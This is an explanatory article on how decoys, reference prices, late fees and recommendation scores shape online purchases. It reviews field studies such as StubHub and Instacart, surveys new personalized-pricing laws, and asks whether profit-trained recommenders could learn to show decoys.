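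The researchers tested whether a highlighted decoy would lead more people to select any flight, the Cheapest or the Fastest, or the target. It did not detectably increase any of these. In one group, 17.26% of users selected at least one flight, compared with 16.92% in the other. The shares selecting the Cheapest or the Fastest were 5.15% and 5.04%. Where both kinds of decoy were available, 2.08% of users selected one of the two flights (target or competitor) and 2.03% selected the other. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group or flight, but all three differences are well within what chance would produce.

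Decoys could affect choices for some flights even if the result across all flights is null, so Rafai and colleagues split the searches in half by the length of the results list, time until departure, price level, and how similar the two main flights were in price and duration. They also separated searches on computers from those on mobile devices. Some results for searches with both kinds of decoy are below.

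| Searches | Selected the competitor | Selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| Longer results lists | 1.14% | 1.00% |
| Shorter results lists | 2.48% | 2.75% |
| Nearer departures | 2.03% | 1.63% |
| Departures more than 28 days away | 1.72% | 2.26% |
| Computer | 2.14% | 2.28% |
| Phone or tablet | 1.51% | 1.41% |

Only the difference for departures more than 28 days away is statistically significant. The splits produced 36 tests, and about two would be significant by chance alone, so this result deserves little weight. It also goes against laboratory findings that time pressure strengthens the effect. Finer splits gave a positive effect in Germany and a reversed one for trips between a week and a month away, but the researchers sensibly draw no strong conclusions from either. They again found no effect when they looked only at each user's first search, to exclude people who had already formed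 firm preferences by searching repeatedly.

The experiment rules out large effects more firmly than small ones. Few people selected a highlighted flight, and the published statistics suggest the test could have missed a difference of up to about a fifth more or fewer selections for the target than for the competitor. Rafai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the main outcomes, the data were between 39 and 66 times more likely if the decoy had no effect than if it had an effect of the size they assumed. But that size was around 0.7 standard deviations, which here would mean raising the share of people choosing the target from 2% to about 12%, more than a seller would need for a decoy to be worth using.

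### Why diamonds and flights came out differently

The 1.8- to 3.2-fold increase for diamonds applies only when buyers detect the dominance, whereas the flight results average over everyone, including people who never compared the highlighted flights. The diamond effect shrinks to perhaps 20% to 24% when undetected cases are included, and a 20% lift is about the largest the flight experiment could have missed. The 14% rise in profit and the null finding therefore conflict less than they appear to, though they don't support each other either.

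Dominance among diamonds also arose differently, from the listed prices, which a retailer can change to make it more common. The flight site could only highlight a flight that was already in the results, so a very careful traveller in either group could in principle have compared the same options. Rafai and colleagues doubt that this explains the null result, because searches returned more than 38 itineraries on average, too many for most people to consider, and the length of the list made no difference. They take more seriously the possibility that their decoys were badly placed. Kaptein and colleagues showed in 2016 that the size of the effect depends on how far the decoy is from the other two options, and built an algorithm to find the best position. A shop that sets its own prices can use this algorithm, but a flight aggregator can't, because it doesn't set prices or flight times.

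Diamonds are also easier to compare than flights. Two stones with the same cut, colour and clarity differ mainly in weight and price, but a slower and more expensive flight may leave at a better hour or be with an airline the traveller prefers, in which case it isn't a decoy for her. Simonson's condition that people must see that one option dominates another is therefore harder to meet with flights. Exact prices may help, since Cui and colleagues found in 2021 that decoys worked better with precise prices than with rounded ones.

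Search effort could strengthen or weaken a decoy's effect. A diamond buyer who finds a larger stone at a lower price has found a bargain that may soon disappear, which UBC Sauder suggests gives buyers of expensive stones a stronger motive to buy at once. The flight site put its decoy at the top of the page, where travellers could notice it without effort, but they could also check a rival site in seconds. The baked-bean shoppers had to walk to another shop to compare its beans. Rafai and colleagues had no record of what people did on other sites, so they couldn't directly test whether search effort explained the results.

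The flight study has the stronger design, because random assignment rules out the explanation that better deals simply sell faster. The diamond study covers actual sales in a setting more favourable to decoys, but its result depends on a model. A randomised experiment in which a jeweller shows or hides dominated stones would be much more conclusive than either study.

### Decoys inside recommendation lists

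When a site recommends an item, it implies that the item is worth the buyer's attention, which a shop doesn't imply about everything it stocks. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* (2023) reports a randomised laboratory experiment with decoys in recommendation lists. The decoy raised demand for the target in non-personalised lists, as in the classic experiments, but lowered it in personalised lists.

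The paper attributes the reversal to what people expect of a recommender. Someone who sees a general list has no reason to be surprised by a poor item. But if the list is supposed to reflect her tastes, an item plainly worse than the one beside it suggests that the system doesn't work well, and she may trust its other recommendations less. This explanation has an advantage over Frederick's suggestion that a bad product taints similar ones, because tainting should reduce demand for the target in both kinds of list. However, if people lose trust in the whole system, the competitor should lose sales too. A seller would need to know whether the target's lost sales went to the competitor or disappeared.

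If the reversal holds outside the laboratory, a shop that inserts decoys into its "chosen for you" section could lose sales of the item it wants to promote. But the reversal doesn't explain the flight result. The flight site picked its highlighted flights by price and duration, not by the user's tastes, so the ordinary decoy effect should have appeared there. Rafai and colleagues cite two experiments on copies of commercial sites that did find the effect. One, by Gomez and colleagues, imitated sites selling speakers and restaurant menus. The other, by Weinmann and colleagues, reproduced a Kickstarter campaign and gave the choices real financial consequences. Both used volunteers who knew they were in a study.

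Sites may also show decoys unintentionally. In *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites* (2022), Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues copied the top 100 results for "monitor" on Amazon Japan, Amazon Australia and the Chinese retailer JD.com every day for 30 days. They checked each row for a monitor dominated by another in the same row. On an average day, they found decoys in about 5 of the 25 rows on each Amazon site and about 11 of the 20 rows on JD.com. Mo and colleagues point out that these counts aren't evidence of intent. Any long list of products at varying prices will contain some bad deals.

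To test whether these decoys affected choices, the researchers built copies of the pages and asked 20 university students to pick the most interesting monitor in each row. The students first saw rows in which an ordinary monitor replaced each decoy, and then the original rows. Without the decoys, the average selection rate on the Amazon Japan copy was 24.9 percentage points lower for targets and 11.5 points lower for competitors. On the other two copies, the drop for targets was four to five times the drop for competitors.

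The sample is tiny, nobody bought anything, and every student saw the decoy-free rows first, so practice or boredom could account for some of the change. A decent replacement monitor would also take choices from the other items in its row, usually most from the most popular one, so the target could lose more than its rivals without any decoy effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the JD.com copy the competitors were more popular and the targets still lost more. The counts of decoys are more useful than the experiment, because they suggest that shoppers meet dominated products all the time, whether or not anyone put them there to influence a sale.

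Decoys may also affect which search results people click. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, reanalysed three sets of laboratory logs from people doing assigned tasks on Chinese search engines. They counted a search result as having a decoy if a similar but clearly less relevant result appeared within five positions of it. After adjusting for position, task and person, they found that having a decoy multiplied the odds of a click by about 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4 in the three sets. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 would raise a result's click rate from 14% to 19%. The pilot study by Chen, Sakai and colleagues (2023), in *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, had presented the first two effects as 36.3% and 21.7% increases in the likelihood of a click, but those figures are changes in log-odds.

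The unadjusted click rates are weaker evidence of a decoy effect. Rates with and without a decoy were identical in the first set, slightly different in the second, and clearly different only in the third (30.6% with a decoy, 17.5% without). Even in the adjusted figures, people may have clicked the results with decoys because those results were better. A result could have a decoy only if it was at least two grades more relevant than its neighbour, so the least relevant results could appear only in the comparison group, and the analysis didn't adjust for relevance.

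### Taking decoys out of a list

A site can limit decoy effects without deleting products. Teppan, Felfernig and Isak found in 2011 that a well-designed decoy increased how often people chose the target in a system for selling financial services. The next year, Teppan and Felfernig published a method for reducing this effect. As Mo and colleagues describe it, the method gives every item one score based only on its own attributes and another that also depends on nearby items, rising when they are weaker.

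Suppose two savings accounts each score 60 on their own, and a third, plainly worse than the first, scores 45. If the third account sits beside the first, the first might seem like a 66. The six-point gap is the estimated bias. The program can reduce it by moving the third account away, so that the first two look equally good again. Mo and colleagues report that user experiments supported the method, but reordering only helps if people mostly compare items that are close together.

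There is some evidence that shoppers compare products within a row. Mo and colleagues had another 27 students browse the first three pages of monitors on each of the three shopping sites. Between 11% and 14% of consecutive clicks fell in the same row, against 2% to 3% expected if clicks were random across the three pages. If the students stayed on the first page, though, the observed rate would be only about 1.5 to 2 times the rate expected by chance. People evidently compare across rows too, so moving a decoy to another row may weaken its effect without eliminating it. Replacing the decoy with an ordinary product, as Mo and colleagues did in their experiment, is more thorough, but the decoy's seller then loses its place in the results.

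Chen and colleagues score the ranking system instead of editing its lists. Their metric rewards highly relevant results and penalises pairs in which one result is a decoy for another. It includes relevance because a search engine that returned only irrelevant pages would have no decoys. On 97 standard test topics, two neural retrieval models, TCT-ColBERT and SPLADE++, did well on both relevance and the new metric. Some of this agreement is expected because the metric itself rewards relevance, but it suggests that a search engine can show fewer decoys without giving worse answers.

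Removing decoys isn't always good for the buyer. If the jeweller hides the $10,000 one-carat diamond, nobody can buy it by mistake, but shoppers also lose a sign that $9,500 is a low price for a larger stone.

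## Price frames: anchors, reference prices and late fees

Shopping pages show buyers many numbers to compare with, such as crossed-out former prices, star ratings and "you save" labels. Psychologists call a number an anchor if people see it before making a judgement and it pulls their judgement towards it. For prices, the most important comparison is with the reference price, which is the price a buyer treats as normal. Sellers influence the reference price through both what they charge and what they display, so the effect can continue after the buyer leaves the page.

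### How a reference price moves

Economists often assume that a buyer updates her reference price each time she sees the product:

next reference = a × old reference + (1 − a) × price seen

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how long she remembers. If a is 0.8, she keeps four-fifths of her old idea of a normal price and takes one-fifth from the latest price. A simple formula for demand is then

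demand = 200 − p + 0.5(r − p)

where p is the price and r the reference. The part 200 − p is the ordinary response to price. The rest is the reference effect: each dollar below the reference adds half a sale, and each dollar above it removes half a sale.

The shop sells 100 items when its price and buyers' reference price are both $100. Suppose it changes only the frame, keeping the price at $100 but adding a label that reads "was $130". If buyers believe the label and treat $130 as the normal price, demand rises to 115 items and revenue rises from $10,000 to $11,500.

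A real price cut works differently. The table follows a shop that charges $80 for four periods and then goes back to $100.

| Period | Price | Reference | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | $100.0 | 130.0 | $10,400 |
| 2 | $80 | $96.0 | 128.0 | $10,240 |
| 3 | $80 | $92.8 | 126.4 | $10,112 |
| 4 | $80 | $90.2 | 125.1 | $10,010 |
| 5 | $100 | $88.2 | 94.1 | $9,410 |

The sale brings in $762 more than four periods at $100 would have. But when the price returns to $100, it looks expensive, and the shop sells 94.1 items in period 5 instead of 100, losing $590. It loses another $472 in period 6, by which time the losses exceed the gain from the sale. The losses shrink by a fifth each period and eventually add up to about $2,950.

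After the sale ends and the page no longer shows a discount, some buyers refuse to pay the $100 they would have paid before it. This barely meets the definition of a lasting preference change, because the effect fades and may only reflect a belief about what the product costs or an expectation of another sale. In a real shop, the drop in purchases could also come from people having stocked up while the price was low.

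The "was $130" label raises the same problem. If it affects buyers only while it is on the screen, the shop gains 15 sales once. If buyers remember $130 as the normal price, the gain continues after the label is removed, with 12 extra sales in the next period, 9.6 in the one after, and eventually 75 in total, including the first 15. A shop could find out which is happening by removing the label for everyone, then comparing later purchases by people who had seen it with those by people who hadn't.

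### What a profit-maximising seller does with it

A short-sighted seller with no costs sets the price that maximizes revenue in the current period. If buyers' reference price is $100, that price is about $83, which earns $10,417. Charging $83 lowers the reference price, so the best price in the next period is slightly lower. The seller eventually settles at $80 and earns $9,600 a period, 4% less than at a constant $100. A seller who gave future periods the same weight as the present would have stayed at $100. Accounting for buyers' memory of past prices can therefore lead a seller to discount less.

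Popescu and Wu (2007) studied the general problem for a monopolist in *Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects*. They proved that under the seller's best price path, buyers either always perceive a discount or always perceive a surcharge. In the example, a patient seller whose buyers start with a reference price of $130 would charge about $105.50, then $104.60, then $103.80, continuing down towards $100. The reference price also falls, from $130 to about $125 and then $121, but it stays above the price, so every price looks like a bargain. If buyers start with a reference price of $70, the seller begins near $94.50 and gradually raises the price, and every price looks a little high.

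In this example, at least, a seller has much more to gain from a believable "was" price than from a carefully sequenced series of markdowns. Starting at $130 and lowering the price over time earns about $124 more, over all future periods combined, than charging $100 throughout. A high starting reference price adds about $7,500, even if the price never moves from $100.

Those calculations assume that the seller knows how buyers respond. *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017) proposes Thompson Pricing, a method for a seller who doesn't. The program keeps a range of possible demand models, draws one at random according to how probable it seems, sets prices as if that model were true, and updates the probabilities from the resulting sales. Because the models include price history, the seller "can learn to influence consumer behavior by judiciously sequencing prices", according to the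 paper. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (2024), the seller also estimates buyers' responses from data. When buyers start from the highest possible reference price, the best policy in that paper's model is a series of markdowns.

Such work shows that software could learn to manage reference prices if buyers behave as the models assume, but not that any shop's software does so. A price history alone would be poor evidence of it. Hu, Chen and Hu (2016) found that when demand responds more to gains than to losses, even a short-sighted seller's prices can fluctuate in complicated ways, so an erratic series of discounts may look like a scheme even when it comes from a program that doesn't account for later periods. In all these models, the seller changes the price, and the buyer's idea of a normal price changes as a result.

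### Fees that arrive late

In August 2015 StubHub, an American marketplace for resold tickets, ran an experiment on several million users. Until then, its listings had shown prices with fees and taxes included. A random half of the users kept seeing these prices, while the other half saw only the seller's price until checkout. Both groups owed the same total for the same ticket, so any difference in their behavior came from the frame.

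Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, report that showing fees early reduced the number and quality of tickets people bought. Users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to complete a purchase. If the 21% refers to spending per user, the average purchase was about 6% larger. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the revenue difference to ticket quality.

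Hiding a percentage fee until checkout would help sell better seats because it makes the price difference between seats look smaller. Suppose the fee is 15%, and a back-row seat is listed at $100 and a front-row seat at $150. The front-row seat actually costs $57.50 more, but a buyer who hasn't seen the fee thinks it costs $50 more. Someone who would pay at most $160 might also pick the front-row seat and see the $172.50 total only at checkout. StubHub's records of users' clicks suggest that showing fees late made prices harder to compare.

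Some buyers in that position will go back and choose again, and others will pay. A completed purchase shows that the buyer preferred paying the total to starting again or leaving, but not that she would have chosen that seat from a list of full prices. A late fee is therefore a more troubling frame than a decoy, which hides no facts from the buyer, because she learns part of the price only after choosing.

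Blake and colleagues found that the effect of late fees persisted beyond the first purchase and reached experienced users. This isn't evidence of a lasting preference change, because the late fees were still in place. Sellers also responded to the frame by listing better tickets, so a change in presentation can alter what is for sale even if buyers' tastes stay the same.

Governments have acted against late fees. According to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), Canada banned them for ticket sales, and in June 2019 its Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million plus $500,000 in costs. Steven Tadelis, one of the StubHub researchers, said he could think of no good reason for any country to allow the practice. According to Deceptive Design, a website that tracks manipulative interfaces, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub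 over hidden fees in August 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees, which took effect in May 2025, requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise, but like the Canadian ban, it doesn't limit how much they charge.

### Recommendation scores as anchors

Many recommenders display a prediction beside each item, such as "4.5 stars for you", which is meant to reflect what the system has learned about the viewer's taste. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) used three laboratory experiments to test whether the prediction also affects that taste, or at least people's reports of it. Participants saw a predicted rating, watched a television programme and then rated it. In another experiment they rated jokes. People who saw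 a higher prediction tended to give a higher rating, even when the experimenters had made up or altered the prediction, and larger alterations moved the ratings further.

The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, which suggests that the number on the screen didn't sway them purely mechanically. A viewer who trusts the system may treat "4.5 stars" as evidence that the programme has merits she missed, and revise her opinion much as she would after talking to a friend with good taste. Her reasoning isn't foolish, even if the number is random and misleads her.

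A higher rating could still mean only that the viewer used the scale differently. If she enjoyed the programme as much as before but wasn't sure whether it deserved three stars or four, a displayed 4.5 would lead her to choose four. The same researchers therefore also tested willingness to pay. In experiments with digital songs, randomly assigned star ratings changed how much people were willing to pay, and so did errors that the researchers added to real predictions. These changes are harder to explain by how people use a rating scale. But people were still responding to information on the screen, so the results are weak evidence of what they would pay for the song a month later.

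Displayed scores also contaminate the data that recommenders learn from. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius and colleagues describe a loop in which the system shows a prediction, the user consumes the item and rates it, and the system uses that rating to improve its predictions. If the prediction has affected the rating, the system is partly learning from its own output, which they call preference pollution.

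In a hypothetical example, a viewer would give a film 3 stars if she saw no predicted score. The system predicts 4, she moves a fifth of the way towards it, and she reports 3.2. The system then measures its error as 0.8 stars when the true error was 1. Its engineers will think it more accurate than it is, and its next model will slightly overestimate how much she likes such films. If that model predicts 3.2 for the next similar film and she again moves a fifth of the way, she reports 3.04. Honest learning can therefore correct the mistake over time, but a company that deliberately inflated its scores would keep reintroducing it.

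In later experiments, a list of recommended items without numerical predictions appeared to avoid the bias, while adding ratings to the same kind of list brought it back. This suggests that a site can remove the anchor by keeping its recommendations and dropping the scores, although the order it chooses for the items is still a frame.

### The Instacart price tests

In September 2025 three American groups, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, asked volunteers to shop at the same time on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. In each of five tests, the volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop in their baskets, took screenshots and stopped before paying. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Among those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest.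 A dozen Lucerne eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments. It told retailers that the software could raise sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on additional sales by 2% to 5%. It also said on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

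The groups multiplied the 7% by a family's yearly grocery bill to get a possible cost of about $1,200 a year. That figure assumes that one family always sees the most expensive basket and another always sees the cheapest. If Instacart reassigns prices each time, the high and low prices will mostly cancel out. The screenshots come from single sessions, so they don't show how long a shopper keeps the same prices.

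Kundu, in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, wrote that prices varied with customers' profiles, but the groups' own analysis found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. That fits the company's claim that it varied prices at random. However, the sample was too small to detect small differences between types of customers. Of the 437 people who sent in data, only 193 sent screenshots complete enough to use, or about 39 per test. The researchers also had no record of what participants had browsed or bought elsewhere.

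If the tests were randomized, they were a standard way to measure willingness to pay. They varied prices to learn about buyers' preferences, which did not require changing those preferences. As a side effect, they may have slightly shifted buyers' reference prices. Under the updating rule above, with a = 0.8, someone who saw eggs at $4.79 would leave with a reference price 16 cents higher than someone who saw them at $3.99.

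In one part of the investigation, only the frame varied. In *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries*, Jacobs describes a box of Premium crackers on sale for $3.99 to everyone at a Seattle Safeway. The "original" price beside it ranged from $5.93 to $6.69, so some shoppers appeared to save 33% and others 40%. This is the "was $130" label in a real shop, and comparing the groups' purchases would show how much the label affected buying. Instacart or Safeway may have that comparison, but the volunteers' screenshots can't provide it because none of the volunteers bought the crackers.

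Laws on false former prices deal with this kind of frame. Under the FTC's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing, a former price should be one at which the seller genuinely offered the product for a reasonable period. European Union law is more exact and generally requires a seller who announces a reduction to give the lowest price of the previous 30 days. A shop that shows several former prices for one box of crackers would struggle to defend all of them under either standard.

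Instacart stopped the tests on 22 December 2025. *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the company had offered them to retailers since 2023 and would no longer support any item price testing. The previous week, Instacart had agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle FTC claims about fees, including allegations that it advertised free delivery without clearly disclosing service fees of up to 15%. Instacart denied wrongdoing. The settlement did not concern the price tests, but Reuters reported at about the same time that the FTC had also demanded information about Eversight.

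In January 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, demanded Instacart's agreements with retailers and an account of how it chose people for its tests. Instacart had stopped varying the price of items such as eggs, but James's office noted in its release, *Attorney General James Demands Answers from Instacart about Algorithmic Pricing*, that the company's announcement left its partners free to keep testing promotions and discounts. Retailers could therefore still vary how large a bargain appeared to be.

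### Personal prices and the evidence for them

The FTC had already begun studying what it called surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses data about a person to set their price. In 2024 it ordered eight companies that offered such pricing products to explain how the products worked. It published preliminary findings in January 2025. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) summarises them as showing that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a basket. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Personalized Pricing Enforcement Policy* adds that some retailers used mouse movements.

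In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a retailer identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows her the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. The report classifies this as pricing, although the recommender only selects which thermometers she sees and doesn't change their prices. A rule against charging two people different prices for the same thermometer would therefore not stop a shop from showing them different thermometers.

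The study is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often shops use them. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* quotes the FTC, under new leadership, as saying that the earlier study examined only middlemen and "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies that deal directly with the public to describe their pricing: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They had 45 days to answer.

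Several companies deny using personal data to set individual prices. In *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Delta says that it has never used, tested or planned fares that target individuals with personal data, and JetBlue says that all customers have access to the same fares. Walmart, Target and Instacart make similar statements about their prices. Such denials often don't cover discounts. Uber and Lyft say they don't use personal data to set base fares but acknowledge using it for promotions, according to *FTC probes data-driven pricing*. In 2026 Consumer Reports compared quotes for the same rides on 30 routes, requested within minutes of one another, and found a median gap of 42.4% between the lowest and highest groups of prices. Demand can change within minutes, so the gap doesn't establish personal pricing. Consumer Reports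 also judged that 12.4% of the advertised discounts it examined started from inflated original prices, so passengers offered those discounts may have been paying the ordinary fare.

### What the new laws cover

American states and cities passed laws on personal pricing without waiting for the FTC to find out how common it is. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* covers most of the state laws, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) describes the city's law. The main rules in late November 2026 were as follows.

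| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must label a price that an algorithm set using the buyer's personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for most food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not set prices from personal data; many other online sellers must disclose it | Starts 1 July 2027 |
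| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Would ban algorithmic pricing that uses personal data | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor |
| New York City | Bans the same practice, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed on 12 November 2026, starts a year after the mayor signs |
| United States, FTC policy | Would treat undisclosed personal pricing as potentially deceptive or unfair | Proposed in August 2026 |

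*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New Jersey has also restricted surveillance pricing and that Seattle's ban became law in October 2026. The FTC extended the comment period on its proposal to 21 November. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Personalized Pricing Practices* stresses that the proposal creates no new legal duties, and the FTC accepts that it has no power to ban personalized pricing outright.

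Nearly all these rules apply only when a seller uses personal data. If Instacart varied its prices at random, as it claims, the rules largely don't cover the best-documented case of different people seeing different prices. Instacart put New York's required notice on some pages. Reuters' *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026) reports that the company explained there that some prices might vary because of random tests, and that it used personal information for delivery fees and promotions. Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a prominent label for anyone in a price test, including a random one.

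Lawmakers have also had trouble with discounts, because giving some people a discount can have the same effect as charging others more. Suppose a shop wants most customers to pay $10 and a few to pay $12. It can list the product at $10 and charge the few $2 extra, or list it at $12 and send everyone else a $2 coupon. Each customer pays the same price either way, but the laws in Maryland and Connecticut exempt many kinds of discount and would treat the two versions differently. The coupon version also gives every buyer a reference price of $12, so most of them think they have a bargain. A rule that permits only the coupons may strengthen this framing effect without changing what anyone pays.

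New York City's law permits discounts based on what a customer has bought from the same business, but not if the business combines that history with browsing data or a purchased profile to decide who gets the coupon. The state bill goes further in one respect, since it would generally prohibit sellers from using such pricing to set a reference price as well as the price a customer pays. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* explains that, under the proposal, a seller could break existing law by advertising a "special price" that it had raised because it expected the customer to pay more.

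A required notice also frames the price. New York's must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", whether the data raised or lowered the price. The National Retail Federation called the wording "ominous" and sued, arguing that the law breached retailers' freedom of speech. Jacobs reports in *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning* that a federal judge declined to block the law and left the wider constitutional questions for later. Chad Yoes, a former Walmart pricing executive, warns that the notice could put people off loyalty offers that save them money. Connecticut's version avoids some of that problem because it states that the seller used personal data to increase the price, and it isn't required for discounted prices.

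## Whether a system trained on clicks or profit learns to use decoys

In most of the field studies, a person decided to show the decoy. Rafai and colleagues programmed the flight site to search for one, and artists on pixivFANBOX priced their own decoys. A recommender trained on clicks or profit might learn to use decoys without being programmed to, because some slates that contain one bring in more clicks or profit.

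A system trained on clicks or profit can learn to use decoys only if four conditions hold. Its logs must include slates with and without dominated items, so that it can compare them. Its model must be able to represent how one item affects the sales of another. The system must control something that can create a decoy, such as which items appear together, their order or their prices. Finally, the decoy must add more clicks or profit, through its effect on neighbouring items, than an ordinary product would in the same slot.

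Large shops probably meet the condition on logs by accident, since Mo and colleagues found dominated monitors in about a fifth of the rows on Amazon's sites. But nobody placed those monitors at random, and a dominating product, like the larger diamond, may sell well just because it is a good deal. A model trained on such logs may attribute to the decoy sales that came from the low price, and then place bad products next to bargains for no gain. Live tests would reveal the mistake, so a company that tests its changes should keep mostly the decoys that work.

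Control over prices varies more, because a jeweller can change its prices to create a decoy and a flight aggregator can't. Retrieval and ranking usually come before re-ranking, and they keep the products that people tend to click or buy. Hardly anyone clicks or buys a decoy, so few would reach the re-ranker. The decoy most likely to reach it is a product that sells well on other pages but is dominated on this one.

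### Scores for items and scores for slates

*Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2018) explains why the form of the model matters. Most ranking models compute a score U(x) from the features of item x alone and sort the items by score. If the target scores below the competitor on one page, it scores below it on every page. Such a model cannot learn that a third item reverses the order of the first two, however much data it is trained on.

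A model can represent the reversal if it scores each item based on both the item itself and the other items on the slate. Pfannschmidt and colleagues propose two designs, one of which adds the average "support" an item receives from the others to the item's own score. In their example, the items' own scores are all zero. Item a receives support of 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d. Item b receives 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d.

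| Items on the slate | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60 | (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.50 |
| a, b and d | (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.40 | (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55 |

Replacing c with d puts b ahead of a, although neither a nor b has changed. The other design averages the descriptions of all the items into one summary of the slate and scores each item against it. This is faster because the computation grows in proportion to the number of items instead of its square. Re-rankers such as SetRank get the same ability from self-attention, a neural-network operation that updates each item's description with information from every other item on the slate.

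A single-item model trained on logs that contain decoys tends to remove them. It gives the decoy a low score, because almost nobody picks it, and the target a slightly inflated one. The next version of the page therefore promotes the target and drops the decoy. The target's sales then fall back to their normal level, and later training should correct its score.

A company can also end up using decoys even if none of its models can represent them. Suppose its designers test two layouts of a subscription page and keep the one that earns more. If that layout contains a decoy, the company adopts the decoy without anyone needing to know why the layout earned more.

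### What a decoy has to earn

An invented example illustrates the cost of the slot. A shop shows three products with margins of $10, $30 and $15, which 40%, 30% and 10% of visitors buy. The shop earns 0.40 × $10 + 0.30 × $30 + 0.10 × $15 = $14.50 per visitor. It then replaces the third product with a decoy for the second, and the decoy also has a margin of $30.

| Slate | First product | Second product | Third slot | Buy nothing | Profit per visitor |
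|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% | $14.50 |
| Strong decoy | 33% | 42% | 1% | 24% | $16.20 |
| Weak decoy | 39% | 34% | 1% | 26% | $14.40 |

A decoy that replaces the third product brings in $0.30 per visitor instead of $1.50, so it has to add at least $1.20 through the other two products to make up the difference. The strong decoy adds $2.90, because the second product gains $3.60 and the first loses $0.70. The weak decoy adds only $1.10, so it isn't worth showing.

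The same re-ranker, serving the same shop and customers, would use the strong decoy if trained to predict profit but reject it if trained to predict purchases, because the decoy lowers purchases from 80% of visitors to 76%. Even the weak decoy might be profitable if the page has room for a fourth product, since it would then displace nothing.

Whether the system can detect the effect also depends on the effect's size. By the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the shop would need to show each slate to about 760 visitors to detect the $1.70 gain from the strong decoy. If the gain were 1% of profit, closer to the size of the shift that Devine and colleagues found for wine, it would need about 91,000 visitors per slate, in a shop where four visitors in five buy something. A catalogue of 1,000 products contains about 166 million sets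 of three, so no shop can learn about decoys by testing each slate separately. A model has to generalise from prices, ratings and other attributes, learning something like "a product sells better beside one that costs more and has a lower rating".

### Choice models with room for a decoy

Economists and operations researchers often estimate a model of how people choose, then search for the slate that earns the most under that model. If that model is the logit from the first section, a shop has very little to gain from a decoy. When the shop adds a product, the new profit per visitor is a weighted average of the old profit per visitor and the new product's margin. The product therefore raises profit only if its margin exceeds the old profit per visitor, and a product that almost nobody buys barely changes profit either way. As a result, maximising profit under a logit fills the page with high-margin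 products.

A halo logit adds a term for each pair of products. The probability that a visitor buys product i from slate S is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(vₖ + Σⱼ hₖⱼ))

where vᵢ is the product's own value, hᵢⱼ is the effect of product j's presence on product i, each sum over j runs over the other products in S, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. If every h is zero, this is the ordinary logit. The strong decoy corresponds to an h of about −0.375 on the first product and +0.154 on the second, which multiply their choice weights by 0.69 and 1.17.

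The two models can lead a seller to different decisions about the same swap. Suppose the decoy's margin is $10 instead of $30. The ordinary logit predicts that 1% of visitors will buy the decoy and that the ratio between the other two options' sales won't change. That gives a profit of $14.40 with the decoy, which is too low to justify replacing the original slate. The halo logit predicts $16.00, so a seller using it would show the decoy. With a $30 margin, the swap is also more profitable under the ordinary logit, by about ten cents, because of the decoy's own occasional sales. A seller could therefore show a decoy without predicting that it would shift buyers between the other two options.

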